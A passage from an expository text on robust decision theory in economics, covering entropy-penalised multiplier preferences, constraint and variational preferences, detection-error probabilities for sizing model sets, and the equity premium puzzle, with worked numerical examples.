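where E is the expectation under the baseline. The saver can therefore calculate the rating without searching through any alternative models. If V is normally distributed with variance s², for example, the worst-case model lowers its mean by s²/θ and the rating falls by half that amount. The penalty makes up the difference.

Two equally likely states show the sizes involved. Suppose a plan gives a utility of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and θ is 1. The good state's weight is 0.5 × exp(−1), or 0.184, and the bad state's is 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives the good state a worst-case probability of 0.27. The relative entropy is 0.11, and the rating is 0.27 + 1 × 0.11 = 0.38. Other values of θ give the following results:

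| θ | Worst-case probability of the good state | Relative entropy | Multiplier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

An infinite θ gives the plan's ordinary expected utility, and a θ close to zero gives roughly the utility of its worst outcome. There is no breakdown point here because utility cannot fall below 0, whereas the saver's losses have no limit.

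### The same worst case, different choices

Each row of the table also solves a constraint problem. If the opponent had a fixed entropy limit η of 0.11 instead of a penalty θ of 1, the worst-case model would again give the good state a probability of 0.27. θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy limit, the rate at which the constraint rating falls as the limit loosens. With θ = 1, raising η from 0.11 to 0.12 lowers the rating by about 0.01.

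The two kinds of preference lead to the same worst-case model for a single plan, but they are not interchangeable because they rate the plan differently. The constraint rating is 0.27, the expected utility under that model, while the multiplier rating of 0.38 also includes the penalty. This difference can change the choice between plans. The farmer choosing between a thirsty crop (worth 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one) and a hardy crop (worth 40 in any year) was indifferent at a radius of 0.020, where the worst-case probability of a wet year is 0.40. A θ of about 247 gives the thirsty crop the same worst-case model but a rating of 45, so a farmer with multiplier preferences would still plant it, switching only when θ falls below about 122.

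Changing θ can restore the match for one decision but not for all of them, because the θ that corresponds to a given η depends on the plan. Suppose someone chooses between the two-state gamble and a sure utility of 0.3, then between the same options with every utility doubled.

| Option | Constraint rating (η = 0.11) | Multiplier rating (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Sure 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
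| 2 or 0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Sure 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A saver with constraint preferences chooses the sure amount at both low and high stakes. A saver with multiplier preferences chooses the gamble at low stakes and the sure amount at high stakes. When the stakes double, the opponent gains twice as much from each change in probability but faces the same penalty, so it distorts the model further. The worst-case probability of the good state falls from 0.27 to 0.12. Under constraint preferences the radius is fixed, so this probability stays at 0.27 whatever the stakes.

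A decision maker who sets η therefore chooses a set of models once and keeps it for every decision. With a fixed θ, the range of models that effectively matters grows with the stakes. This may be reasonable for someone who worries more about modelling errors when they do more harm, but it makes θ harder to describe as a summary of the evidence.

### What the axioms separate

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of certainty independence rules out this reversal. Under the axiom, mixing two options with the same sure amount in the same proportion does not change which one a person prefers. Each low-stakes option is a half-and-half mixture of the matching high-stakes option and a sure 0, so a person who satisfies the axiom must choose the same way at both stakes.

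In 2006 the economists Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened this axiom. In their version, changing the sure amount in the mixture must not affect the ranking, but changing its weight may. The resulting preferences, which they called variational, rate a plan by

the minimum, over all models q, of expected utility under q plus a cost c(q)

Both of the saver's options are special cases of a general penalty on alternative models. For constraint preferences, the penalty is zero inside the radius and infinite outside it. For multiplier preferences, it is θ times relative entropy. A lower penalty function means more aversion to uncertainty. Hansen and Sargent point out that the axioms do not determine the form of this function, just as the axioms of expected utility do not determine a person's utility function.

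*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that multiplier preferences, which use relative entropy as the penalty, are the only variational preferences that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. They satisfy it because ranking plans by −θ log E[exp(−V/θ)] is the same as ranking them by the baseline expectation of −exp(−V/θ), and in an ordinary expectation any payoff that two plans share cancels out of the comparison. Because the two rankings are the same, someone who trusts the baseline but is more averse to risk could make the same choices.

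This result makes it hard to explain Ellsberg's experiments with multiplier preferences, because the usual choices with the three-colour urn violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose the baseline gives each colour a probability of 1/3, the prize is worth 100 units of utility and θ is 100. If the person distrusts the whole baseline, bets on red and on black are each worth 23.7, and bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" are each worth 54.7. The person has no preference for known odds because the opponent can distort the number of red balls as easily as the number of black ones.

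Multiplier preferences better account for a preference for known odds when there are two separate urns. If the person accepts the odds of the five-and-five urn as known, a bet on it is worth 50, while a bet on the unknown urn with an even baseline is worth 38. This preference appears only when something outside the entropy penalty marks the known odds as trustworthy.

### Plans made in advance

The saver's plan covers many quarters, so it is useful only if the saver will still want to follow it later. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider objected in 2003 that a saver with constraint preferences may not, if a single entropy limit covers the whole future and the saver revises probabilities by the ordinary rule.

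Suppose a fair coin, whose odds the farmer trusts, will decide which of two valleys to plant. The baseline probability of a wet year is one half in both, and the farmer considers every model of the weather with a total relative entropy of at most 0.015. This total is the average of the relative entropies in the two valleys, because each is equally likely to be planted. Before the toss, the worst model for a plan to grow the thirsty crop in whichever valley is chosen lowers the probability of a wet year to 0.414 in both. The plan is then worth 41.4, compared with 40 for the hardy crop, so the farmer prefers it.

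Suppose the coin picks the northern valley and the farmer revises every model in the set. Some of these models put all their distortion in the north, where relative entropy can be as high as 0.030 and the probability of a wet year as low as 0.378. The thirsty crop is then worth only 37.8, so the farmer abandons the plan and plants the hardy crop, although the coin gave no information about the weather.

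Epstein and Schneider's remedy was to limit the models for each step separately and admit every combination. Such a set, which they called rectangular, never produces such a reversal, but it can be much larger than the original set. The smallest rectangular set that contains the farmer's original set allows a relative entropy of 0.030 in both valleys at once, twice the original total. With ten equally likely valleys, it would allow ten times that total. A farmer who chose the radius to exclude implausible models would have to readmit many of them.

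Hansen, Sargent and two colleagues answered the objection in 2006. Multiplier preferences avoid the reversal because total relative entropy is a sum over steps and the penalty parameter θ stays the same. The farmer can use the same formula to rate the thirsty crop in the northern valley before and after the toss. The saver can likewise work backwards one quarter at a time, replacing each expectation of future utility V with −θ log E[exp(−V/θ)].

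For constraint preferences, they answered that the decision maker can keep track of how much distortion the original plan assigned to each branch. After the coin picks the north, the farmer would allow a relative entropy of only 0.015 there and plant the thirsty crop as planned. This works, but the farmer's attitude to the northern valley then depends on what might have happened in the southern one. One could object, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein did about Ellsberg choices, that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

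This complaint is less serious for the saver than for the farmer. Hansen and Sargent show that the saver follows the same decision rule whether the opponent commits to a whole plan of distortions at the start or chooses a new one every quarter. Someone who only wants a usable rule can therefore accept the saver's plan without accepting the theory of revised beliefs behind it. The objection is harder to dismiss for someone who regards the set of models as a statement of what the evidence allows.

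### A list of models and a fear that all are wrong

The saver starts from one baseline, but a central bank or a climate agency may have several serious models and no good reason to prefer one. A single entropy ball wide enough to contain them all would also include many models that nobody takes seriously. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci, treats uncertainty about which of the serious models is right separately from the concern that all of them are wrong.

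The decision maker first lists a set Q of "structured" models, each of which has some scientific or practical motivation. Every other probability distribution is "unstructured" and serves only to represent ways in which the listed models might be wrong. Listed models cost the opponent nothing, and any other model costs θ times its relative entropy from the nearest listed one:

rating = the minimum, over all models p, of expected utility under p + θ × (the smallest relative entropy of p from any q in Q)

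The order of the two minimisations does not matter, so the decision maker can calculate the multiplier rating −θ log E[exp(−V/θ)] with each listed model as the baseline and take the lowest result. This gives multiplier preferences when the list has one model, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to the list alone when θ is infinite. Someone who follows that rule may realise that the listed models are all wrong but does not let this affect the decision.

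For the farmer, the two sources of caution can matter together when neither is enough alone. The thirsty crop has the following ratings:

| Models listed for the probability of a wet year | Infinite θ | θ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 43.8 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 45 | 39.0 |

The hardy crop is worth 40 in every case. A farmer who lists two models but doesn't fear errors in them plants the thirsty crop, as does a farmer who fears errors but lists only one model. A farmer who lists two models and fears errors in them plants the hardy crop.

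Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors derive the rule from two rankings. The first places one action above another only if its multiplier rating is higher under every listed model, so it leaves many pairs of actions unranked. This resembles Bewley's theory, but with a margin for error around each model. The second ranking describes what the person actually chooses. It cautiously completes the first by comparing each action's lowest rating across the models.

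Keeping the layers separate makes it easier to argue about each. Experts can dispute whether a model belongs on the list by looking at its assumptions, but they cannot do this for unlisted models, which have no assumptions to examine. However, the decision maker must now justify both the list and θ, and the opponent can use any model added to the list without penalty.

### Ruling out some errors before penalising the rest

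A decision maker may also trust some parts of a model more than others. A relative entropy penalty is the same for an error in a well-established part as for an equally large error in a doubtful one. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, propose "constrained multiplier" preferences, which exclude some distributions and penalize the rest by their relative entropy.

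In their example, two teams carry out a medical or social experiment. The researcher trusts the first team to follow the protocol but is less sure of the second. Constraint preferences can fix the distribution of the first team's data and allow anything for the second team's, but this treats careful work and wholesale fabrication by the second team as equally plausible. Multiplier preferences penalise fabrication heavily but also allow errors in the first team's data. The combined version requires the first team's data to follow the model and penalises departures in the second team's data more heavily the larger they are.

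The same combination solves the problem with the three-colour urn. Suppose the person allows only models in which the probability of red is exactly 1/3, and penalises changes in the split between black and yellow with a θ of 100. The bet on red is then worth 33.3 and the bet on black 25.3, while "red or yellow" is worth 58.7 and "black or yellow" 66.7. The person therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are Ellsberg's usual choices. The constraint produces them because it holds fixed the odds the person knows.

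Under the axiom behind the new preferences, which Andrews and colleagues call Indirect Pareto, the researcher strictly prefers an uncertain loss to a sure one exactly when both losses can be split into two parts such that constraint preferences favour the uncertain loss in one part and multiplier preferences favour it in the other. The ratings remain easy to calculate if the researcher can write the constraints as known averages. The exponential formula then needs one more number for each constraint, which a computer can find by solving a convex optimisation problem.

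Andrews and colleagues also found that, under squared-error loss, the penalty sometimes doesn't change what a researcher should do with a large sample. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, remains optimal if the researcher imposes no constraints or fixes only the means of certain sample averages. If the researcher also constrains higher moments of those averages, such as their variances, the best estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate plus a linear correction. Economists often specify a complete model but estimate it from the few features of the data they trust. Andrews and colleagues show that this is suboptimal unless the researcher is extremely averse to misspecification.

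When the correction does matter, its size depends on θ, which Andrews and colleagues acknowledge may be hard for researchers to specify. For problems with one parameter and one constraint, they looked for estimators that perform reasonably well across different values of θ. Two simple families of estimators performed nearly as well as far more flexible ones, so researchers with these problems don't need to choose a single θ. The saver still has to choose one, because the amount to save this quarter changes with θ.

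## Detection-error probabilities: a set limited to what data cannot rule out

The saver has to choose θ, the penalty on entropy, and neither the axioms nor the mathematics fixes its value. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, proposed choosing it with a statistical test. The detection-error probability, p, is the chance of error when deciding, from a record of realistic length, whether the baseline or the worst-case model produced the data. If p is close to zero, the saver is guarding against a model that the data have in effect ruled out, and θ should be higher. If p is close to one half, the test does little better than a coin toss, and the saver could reasonably worry about worse models.

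*Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002) had already used p to limit the one parameter that governs a saver's preference for robustness. Anderson and colleagues supplied a general theory, and *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) later recommended using p to restrict robustness to plausible amounts.

### How to calculate p

The procedure has five steps:

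1. Choose a value of θ and solve the decision problem, which gives a plan and its worst-case model.
2. Imagine that the baseline generates a record of N observations, and pick whichever of the two models makes that record more probable. Find the chance of wrongly picking the worst-case model.
3. Imagine that the worst-case model generates the record, and find the chance of wrongly picking the baseline.
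4. Average the two error rates to get p.
5. If p is below the level chosen in advance, raise θ and start again. If p is above it, lower θ. Stop when they match.

The equal weights in step 4 amount to a prior probability of one half for each model. If the models are identical, p is 0.5, and it falls towards 0 as they become more different.

Economists usually carry out steps 2 and 3 by simulation. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, reports that earlier studies simulated 100,000 or 500,000 records from each model and counted the errors, so a single value of p could take a million simulations. In simple cases, a formula gives the same answer.

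### The formula for a shift in the mean

Suppose the saver's opponent moves the mean of each normal shock x from 0 to the same number w in every quarter. One observation contributes the following amount to the log likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the baseline:

−(x − w)²/2 + x²/2 = wx − w²/2

For N independent observations these contributions add up to

ℓ = w(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) − Nw²/2

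and the test picks the worst-case model when ℓ is positive. If the baseline is true, the sum of the shocks has mean 0 and variance N. Then ℓ is normal with mean −Nw²/2 and standard deviation |w|√N, and the test makes an error when ℓ lands more than |w|√N/2 standard deviations above its mean. If the worst-case model is true, the mean of ℓ is +Nw²/2 and the standard deviation is the same, so the test makes an error when ℓ lands more than |w|√N/2 standard deviations below its mean. The two error rates are equal, and

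p = Φ(−|w|√N/2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than z. In this case the test only checks whether the average shock is closer to 0 or to w. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√N, and the test fails when chance carries the average more than half of the way to the wrong value.

The formula also connects p with θ. Suppose each unit of a shock changes the saver's future utility by s, however large the shock is. Exponential tilting then shifts the mean by s/θ, so p = Φ(−s√N/(2θ)). Okubo proved that exact formulas of this kind hold for several standard models of consumption with normal shocks. With 200 observations and a target p of 0.10, for example, θ should be about 5.5 times s.

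A value of p is much easier to interpret than the saver's θ of ten million. If an economist changes the unit of utility, s and θ change in the same proportion and p stays the same. Doubling the stakes of a decision also doubles s, so a decision maker who holds p fixed will double θ and keep the same worst-case model. Holding p fixed therefore removes the reversal in which a saver with a fixed θ gambled at low stakes and played safe at high ones. But θ then no longer describes a stable trait of the person, since it has to change with the problem.

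### The Chernoff bound

In many models ℓ is not normally distributed and the exact error rates are hard to calculate. Anderson and colleagues therefore adapted an upper bound that Herman Chernoff published in 1952.

The derivation begins by writing p as an average under the baseline alone. A record's probability under the worst-case model is e^ℓ times its probability under the baseline. Records with a positive ℓ lead to errors when the baseline generates them, so they count with a weight of 1. Records with a negative ℓ lead to errors when the worst-case model generates them, so they count with a weight of e^ℓ. In both cases the weight is the smaller of e^ℓ and 1, which gives

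p = ½E[min(e^ℓ, 1)]

The smaller of a positive number and 1 never exceeds the number's square root, so p is at most ½E[e^(ℓ/2)]. For the shift in the mean, ℓ/2 is normal under the baseline with mean −Nw²/4 and variance Nw²/4. The expected exponential of a normal variable is the exponential of its mean plus half its variance, so

p ≤ ½exp(−Nw²/8)

Each observation multiplies the bound by exp(−w²/8). The rate w²/8, known as Chernoff entropy, is a quarter of w²/2, the relative entropy for which the saver's opponent is penalized. The penalty and the speed at which the distortion can be detected therefore depend on the same measure of distance. If the shift varies from quarter to quarter, the sum of the squared shifts replaces Nw², and the bound becomes an average over records generated by a model halfway between the two models.

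Anderson and colleagues calculated both quantities for 200 observations, which they treat as 50 years of quarterly data. They also simulated p for the saver, whose worst-case shift varies with the shortfall in consumption, using values of θ that produce shifts of the same sizes.

| Size of shift | p for a constant shift | Chernoff bound | p for the saver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.446 |
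| 0.06 | 0.336 | 0.457 | 0.334 |
| 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.389 | 0.231 |
| 0.16 | 0.129 | 0.264 | 0.099 |
| 0.20 | 0.079 | 0.184 | 0.054 |
| 0.30 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

The bound falls as p does but is a poor substitute for it. Setting the bound to 0.10 would permit a constant shift of 0.25, for which p is 0.036. The constant-shift formula is a good guide to the saver's p for shifts up to about 0.12. Larger distortions are easier to detect in the saver's case than the formula implies, probably because the shift grows with the shortfall.

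### Longer records and smaller sets

Turning the formula round gives the largest shift that a chosen p permits:

|w| = −2Φ⁻¹(p)/√N

For a p of 0.10, the permitted shift w is 2.56/√N. It is 0.36 with 50 observations, 0.18 with 200 and 0.09 with 800, so halving it takes four times as much data. The permitted relative entropy per observation, w²/2, is proportional to 1/N.

The farmer can use rainfall records to set the range of probabilities for a wet year, and gives up the thirsty crop if that range extends down to 0.40. With 50 years of records, a test between 0.40 and the baseline of 0.50 would err about 24 per cent of the time. If the range includes every probability for which this error rate, p, is at least 0.10, the farmer needs about 160 years of records to exclude 0.40 and justify planting the thirsty crop.

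More frequent observation doesn't always help. Anderson and colleagues note that they could have used 600 months in place of 200 quarters. A drift that shifts the quarterly shock by 0.10 standard deviations shifts the monthly shock by only 0.058, because the drift is proportional to the length of the period and the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of that length. The smaller shift offsets the larger number of observations, so p stays at 0.24. To learn about an average, a researcher needs a longer history, which macroeconomists can't produce.

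### Why the length of the record should matter

Most macroeconomists assume rational expectations, under which the people in a model believe the model's probabilities. The usual justification is that people would eventually notice any difference and correct it. Anderson and colleagues reply that this argument assumes people have an endless history to learn from. Econometricians who study the same economy often have too few observations to choose between models. If the people in the model have no more data than the econometricians, they should have similar doubts.

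The detection-error rule discards only the models that the available data would reject, whereas rational expectations discards every model that infinite data would reject. As the data accumulate, the permitted shift shrinks towards zero, so rational expectations is a limiting case of the rule.

The rule also addresses an objection to worst-case reasoning. A decision maker with multiplier preferences behaves like someone who believes the worst-case model without doubt, which would be hard to defend if that model were absurd. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that a minimax choice is reasonable only if the least favourable distribution behind it is reasonable, and Hansen and Sargent quote him at the head of a later paper. When p is high enough, someone who believed the worst-case model could not tell from the available data that the baseline was better.

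### Which values of p are reasonable

Anderson and colleagues do not name a single correct value of p. They describe constant shifts somewhat below 0.2 as difficult to detect and a shift of 0.40 as easy, so they accept values of p down to a little over 0.08. For the saver, they would need a shift of 0.25 to match asset prices, but they describe detection as difficult only up to about half that size, where p is about 0.18. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture based largely on work by Hansen, Sargent and a co-author, treats a p of 0.10 as a moderate fear of misspecification. A working range of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 is consistent with these judgements.

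These values are more permissive than they may seem. Suppose a researcher estimated the baseline mean from the same N observations, so that the average shock in the record is zero. At a p of 0.10, the worst-case mean is 2.56 standard errors from the estimate, at the edge of a 99 per cent confidence interval, and the record is 27 times as probable under the baseline as under the worst-case model. At a p of 0.20, the worst-case mean is 1.68 standard errors away, and the record is about 4 times as probable under the baseline. A conventional 95 per cent interval corresponds to a p of 0.16.

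The choice of p is therefore as conventional as the choice of a significance level, and it can determine the decision. A farmer with 100 years of rainfall records would plant the hardy crop at a p of 0.10 and the thirsty crop at 0.20.

A convention for p is still more useful than one for θ, because the same θ can imply a tiny distortion in one model and an obvious one in another, whereas a p of 0.10 means the same error rate in both. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues argue that θ should vary between environments if it represents doubts about the model, but presumably not if it represents risk aversion. They acknowledge that detection is only one way to limit caution, and suggest looking at the utility that a cautious plan gives up.

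### Testing one alternative at a time

The procedure compares the baseline with a single alternative, although the saver worries about countless models. Anderson and colleagues admit that the test is too simple in some ways, because it treats the two models as equally likely before seeing the data, counts both mistakes as equally bad and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data. They note that other statisticians and economists have derived similar bounds for tests with more than two models and for investigators who can wait for more observations.

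Comparing only two models probably makes the set too small, because it overstates how easily errors can be detected. The comparison assumes that the investigator knows the exact size and direction of the possible shift, which nobody does in practice. At a p of 0.10, an investigator with that knowledge would miss the shift 10 per cent of the time. One who knew only that the mean might not be zero, and who used an ordinary 5 per cent test, would miss the same shift 27 per cent of the time.

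Treating both mistakes as equally serious is harder to defend, because the saver loses a little by preparing for a bad income process that never arrives and may lose much more by failing to prepare for one that does. But the saver's opponent already accounts for the size of these losses when choosing the worst-case model. Including them in the test as well would count them twice, and the set would no longer depend only on what the data can rule out.

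In later work, Hansen and Sargent also put specific parametric alternatives in the set alongside the baseline, so an economist can include a particular rival model as well as models close to the baseline.

### Models that data expose at once or too late

A detection-error probability helps size a set only if the data can leave some doubt about which model produced them. If no record could arise under both models, any record identifies its model and p is 0. The usual condition to rule this case out is absolute continuity, which requires an alternative to give zero probability to every event that has zero probability under the baseline.

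This condition is restrictive in continuous time, which Anderson and colleagues use. Someone who watches a continuously fluctuating variable can calculate its volatility exactly from a short stretch of data by adding up its squared changes over ever shorter intervals. A model with a different volatility is then perfectly detectable, so the worst-case model can change the drift of such a variable but not its volatility. Anderson and colleagues defend this on the grounds that averages are much harder to estimate than variances. They also note that real data arrive at intervals, so nobody can infer volatility exactly. Shocks that are 10 per cent more volatile than the baseline would escape a likelihood-ratio test on 200 quarterly observations about 17 per cent of the time, but would almost never escape one on 50 years of daily data. The condition therefore excludes errors about volatility that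 are worth worrying about for someone with only quarterly data.

A set limited to models that are hard to detect can leave out rare disasters. In *Four types of ignorance*, a comment on a paper by Hansen and Sargent, Uhlig (2015) sees "no a priori reason" to guard only against such models. He argues that policy makers care mainly about avoiding catastrophes, whether or not a test would reveal them. In his example, the effect of a policy depends on a coefficient that is normally 1 but could be 1,000. The baseline gives the catastrophic value a probability of e^−10,000, which is effectively zero, and the alternative gives it a probability of about 1 in 400. The relative entropy is about 25 for one observation, as large as for a shift of seven standard deviations in a normal mean, so any ordinary entropy limit would exclude the alternative. If the coefficient then turned out to be 1,000, the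 policy maker would immediately know which model was right, but only after setting the policy.

This example counts against relative entropy more than against the idea of detection. Over 100 observations, the alternative produces no catastrophe 78 per cent of the time, and the test then picks the baseline. The baseline practically never produces a catastrophe, so p is half of 0.78, or 0.39, which is well above the level needed to count the alternative as hard to detect. Its relative entropy is large because one enormous likelihood ratio dominates the average. The usual procedure would still miss the alternative, since it searches for the worst case with an entropy penalty and calculates p only for the model it finds. An economist who fears disasters has to add models of them to the set by hand, and can then calculate p for each.

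Uhlig also argues that the measure of distance should depend on what the policy maker wants. He compares a loss of y² with a loss of e^(y²) − 1, where y is the deviation from a target. The two losses are almost the same for small deviations. No realistic record could distinguish small, normally distributed shocks from shocks drawn from a t distribution with a million degrees of freedom. Switching from the normal to the t distribution barely changes the expected squared loss, but it makes the expected exponential loss infinite whatever the policy maker does. Any set built from p would include the t distribution, so the worst-case rule could not rank policies under the exponential loss. A limit on detectability therefore limits the harm only if losses don't grow too fast in the tails. The example leads Uhlig to ask whether policy makers should seek rules that are robust to errors in the objective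 itself.

### A decision maker who does not learn

The saver never uses new observations to revise the baseline or drop alternatives. Anderson and colleagues argue that the alternatives in the set would take so long to rule out that a decision maker who discounts the future accepts misspecification as permanent. They contrast this with many economic models of learning, in which people update their estimates but act each period as if the latest one were certainly right.

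The strength of their argument depends on the discount factor. Suppose the saver permits a constant shift of 0.18, which has a p of 0.10 after 200 quarters. Another 200 quarters (50 years) would reduce p to 0.035. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.99, utility 50 years from now has a weight of only 0.13, so the saver has little reason to wait for the extra data. But Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini's saver has a discount factor of 0.9971, which gives that utility a weight of 0.56 and means that more than half of the saver's discounted future comes after the record has doubled.

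A saver could recalculate the set as the data accumulate. Under the 1/√N rule, doubling the data reduces the permitted shift by 29 per cent, so a saver who never recalculates is somewhat too cautious later in life. Anderson and colleagues concede that they have not formally justified the absence of learning and call it an important extension. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) applies detection theory to a decision maker who repeatedly doubts both how the economy evolves and a prior distribution over its hidden states or parameters.

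Recalculation also depends on the old data remaining relevant. If the economy changes every few decades, observations from before the last change are weak evidence about the present, so N may never grow large.

### Estimates and portfolios

Detection-error probabilities have spread from decision theory to the estimation of economic models. Bonhomme and Weidner (2018), in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, consider a researcher who wants to estimate one quantity, such as the effect of a policy, from a reference model that may be wrong. They surround this model with a neighbourhood of alternatives and look for the estimate with the smallest worst-case mean squared error. Following Hansen and Sargent, they choose the size of the neighbourhood to match a detection-error probability, but they apply the threshold to every model in it, not only the most harmful one. No alternative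 is therefore easier to detect than the threshold allows.

Bonhomme and Weidner measure the neighbourhood by a squared distance ε, which they shrink as the sample size n grows so that ε × n stays roughly constant. The distance itself is then proportional to 1/√n, as in the 1/√N rule. For a normal mean, with ε equal to twice the relative entropy, a detection-error probability p of 0.10 gives an ε of about 6.6/n. They do this because it simplifies the formulas and keeps the bias from a wrong model comparable in size with ordinary sampling error. The scheme is an approximation for the sample at hand, since collecting more data does not make a reference model more accurate.

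One of Bonhomme and Weidner's examples is a regression in which an unobserved factor may affect both the explanatory variable and the outcome. Ordinary least squares is precise but biased if such a factor exists. An instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the explanatory variable, removes the bias but may give a very imprecise estimate. Their estimator lies between the two methods and moves towards the instrumental-variable estimate as the neighbourhood grows. Lowering p enlarges the neighbourhood, so the researcher gives up precision for protection against bias. Reporting the estimate for several values of p shows readers how much it depends on that choice. The confidence intervals are wider than usual because they must cover the true value under every model in the neighbourhood.

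Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, fix an investor's set of models before considering any investment. They object that the usual procedure chooses a different θ for each decision problem, whereas the set of plausible models should not depend on what the investor plans to do with it. They also avoid using past data to size the set, because the investor has already used those data to choose the baseline. Instead, the investor imagines a test T years from now. The test has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting the baseline when it is true, and the set contains every alternative that the test would have less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

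If a constant drift moves returns by k standard deviations a year, the chance of detecting it over T years is Φ(k√T − 1.645). This chance stays below 80 per cent as long as k is less than 2.49/√T, so 2.49/√T is the radius of the set for constant drifts. Balter and Pelsser also derive an explicit radius for alternatives whose drift changes at random over time. Their error rates of 5 and 20 per cent are standard in applied statistics. The radius for constant drifts corresponds to a detection-error probability of 0.107, close to the values that macroeconomists use.

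Such a radius can be large for someone choosing a portfolio. Suppose an investor's baseline is that shares return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With a horizon of 25 years, the radius is 0.50, so the investor considers average excess returns from −3 to 13 points. Buying shares and betting against them both lose money in the worst case, so the investor does neither. The investor starts to buy shares only at a horizon of about 63 years. At 100 years, for example, the range is 1 to 9 points and the investor buys some. Balter and Pelsser interpret T as the time over which the investor expects no structural break, and few investors could defend a forecast of 63 years without one.

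## US consumption and share returns: one calibration for two models

Share prices are evidence of how cautious investors are. From 1948 to 2006, US shares returned far more than Treasury bills, and standard theory can explain the gap only if investors are extraordinarily averse to risk. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, asked whether investors might instead have ordinary risk aversion and some doubt about their model of consumption. They used the detection-error probability p to judge how much doubt is plausible in each of two models of consumption, which require very different values of θ.

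### The equity premium puzzle

After inflation, shares returned an average of 2.27 per cent a quarter and Treasury bills 0.32 per cent. The difference, known as the equity premium, averaged 1.95 percentage points with a standard deviation of 7.67 points, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation was 0.254. Any model of investors implies a ceiling on this ratio. That ceiling is called the market price of risk, and it must be at least 0.254 for the model to fit the data.

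Investors demand a premium for holding shares because shares tend to do badly when consumption is low and an extra dollar is worth most. But US consumption is very smooth, with quarterly growth that has a standard deviation of about 0.005, or half a percentage point. In the standard model, the price of risk is roughly this standard deviation times γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. To match US share returns, the model needs a γ of about 50, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility.

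Such a high γ also makes the predicted interest rate far too high. In the standard model, people who dislike uneven consumption across states of the world also dislike uneven consumption over time. Consumption grows by about 2 per cent a year, so people with a γ of 50 would want to borrow heavily against their richer future. The interest rate would then be about 25 per cent a quarter, according to the formulas in QuantEcon's lecture.

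Tallarini (2000), in *Risk-sensitive real business cycles*, avoided this by using preferences that let γ rise while the willingness to shift consumption over time stays fixed. With a γ of 50, the model has the right price of risk and an interest rate of about 0.9 per cent a quarter, which is still too high but no longer implausible.

The economist Robert Lucas was not persuaded. In 2003 he wrote that "No one has found risk aversion parameters of 50 or 100" in how people diversify their portfolios, choose insurance deductibles, get paid for risky occupations or buy lottery tickets. A γ of 50 implies that people would give up 8.7 per cent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent of it. With logarithmic utility, they would give up 0.5 per cent. Tallarini had defended his high values by pointing out that they no longer had the usual side effects, such as high interest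 rates, but this doesn't show that anyone is that averse to risk.

### The same equation with a different meaning

Tallarini's investors rate a consumption plan by working backwards through the equation

Uₜ = cₜ − βθ log E[exp(−Uₜ₊₁/θ)], with θ = 1/[(1 − β)(γ − 1)]

where cₜ is the logarithm of consumption and β is the discount factor. Someone with logarithmic utility and multiplier preferences uses exactly the same equation, with θ as the penalty on distorting the baseline. With a β of 0.995, a γ of 50 is the same thing as a θ of 4.1.

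On this second reading, the investor has a γ of 1 and doubts the forecast of consumption growth. The worst-case model lowers the mean of each quarterly shock by 0.245 standard deviations, so consumption grows by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2.0. If σ is the standard deviation of the shock to consumption and w is the shift in its mean, then

price of risk ≈ σ + |w|

Here σ contributes 0.005 and the shift contributes 0.245, so doubt accounts for about 98 per cent of the price.

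Asset prices can't show which reading is right, because the two investors rank every consumption plan identically. The doubt reading also only partly answers Lucas. If the investor distrusts every probability equally, the gamble over 10 per cent of wealth looks just as bad as before. The investor has to trust the odds of a coin or a lottery and doubt only the growth of the economy. As with Ellsberg's urns, the entropy penalty alone doesn't make that distinction. The distinction is natural for lottery tickets, but less so for earnings in a risky occupation, whose odds nobody knows precisely.

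If γ measures risk aversion, an economist would naturally judge its value by introspecting about gambles. If it measures doubt, the economist would instead ask whether 235 quarters of data are enough to reject the investor's worst-case model.

### Equal penalties and equal detectability

Barillas and colleagues carried out this test for the two models of consumption that Tallarini used. In the random-walk model, the logarithm of consumption grows by an average of 0.495 per cent a quarter, and every shock permanently changes its level. In the trend-stationary model, consumption fluctuates around a fixed trend, and each shock fades by 2 per cent a quarter, so half of it is gone in about eight and a half years. The estimated shocks are the same size in both models. Tallarini notes that such models are hard to tell apart with statistical tests because departures from trend last so long.

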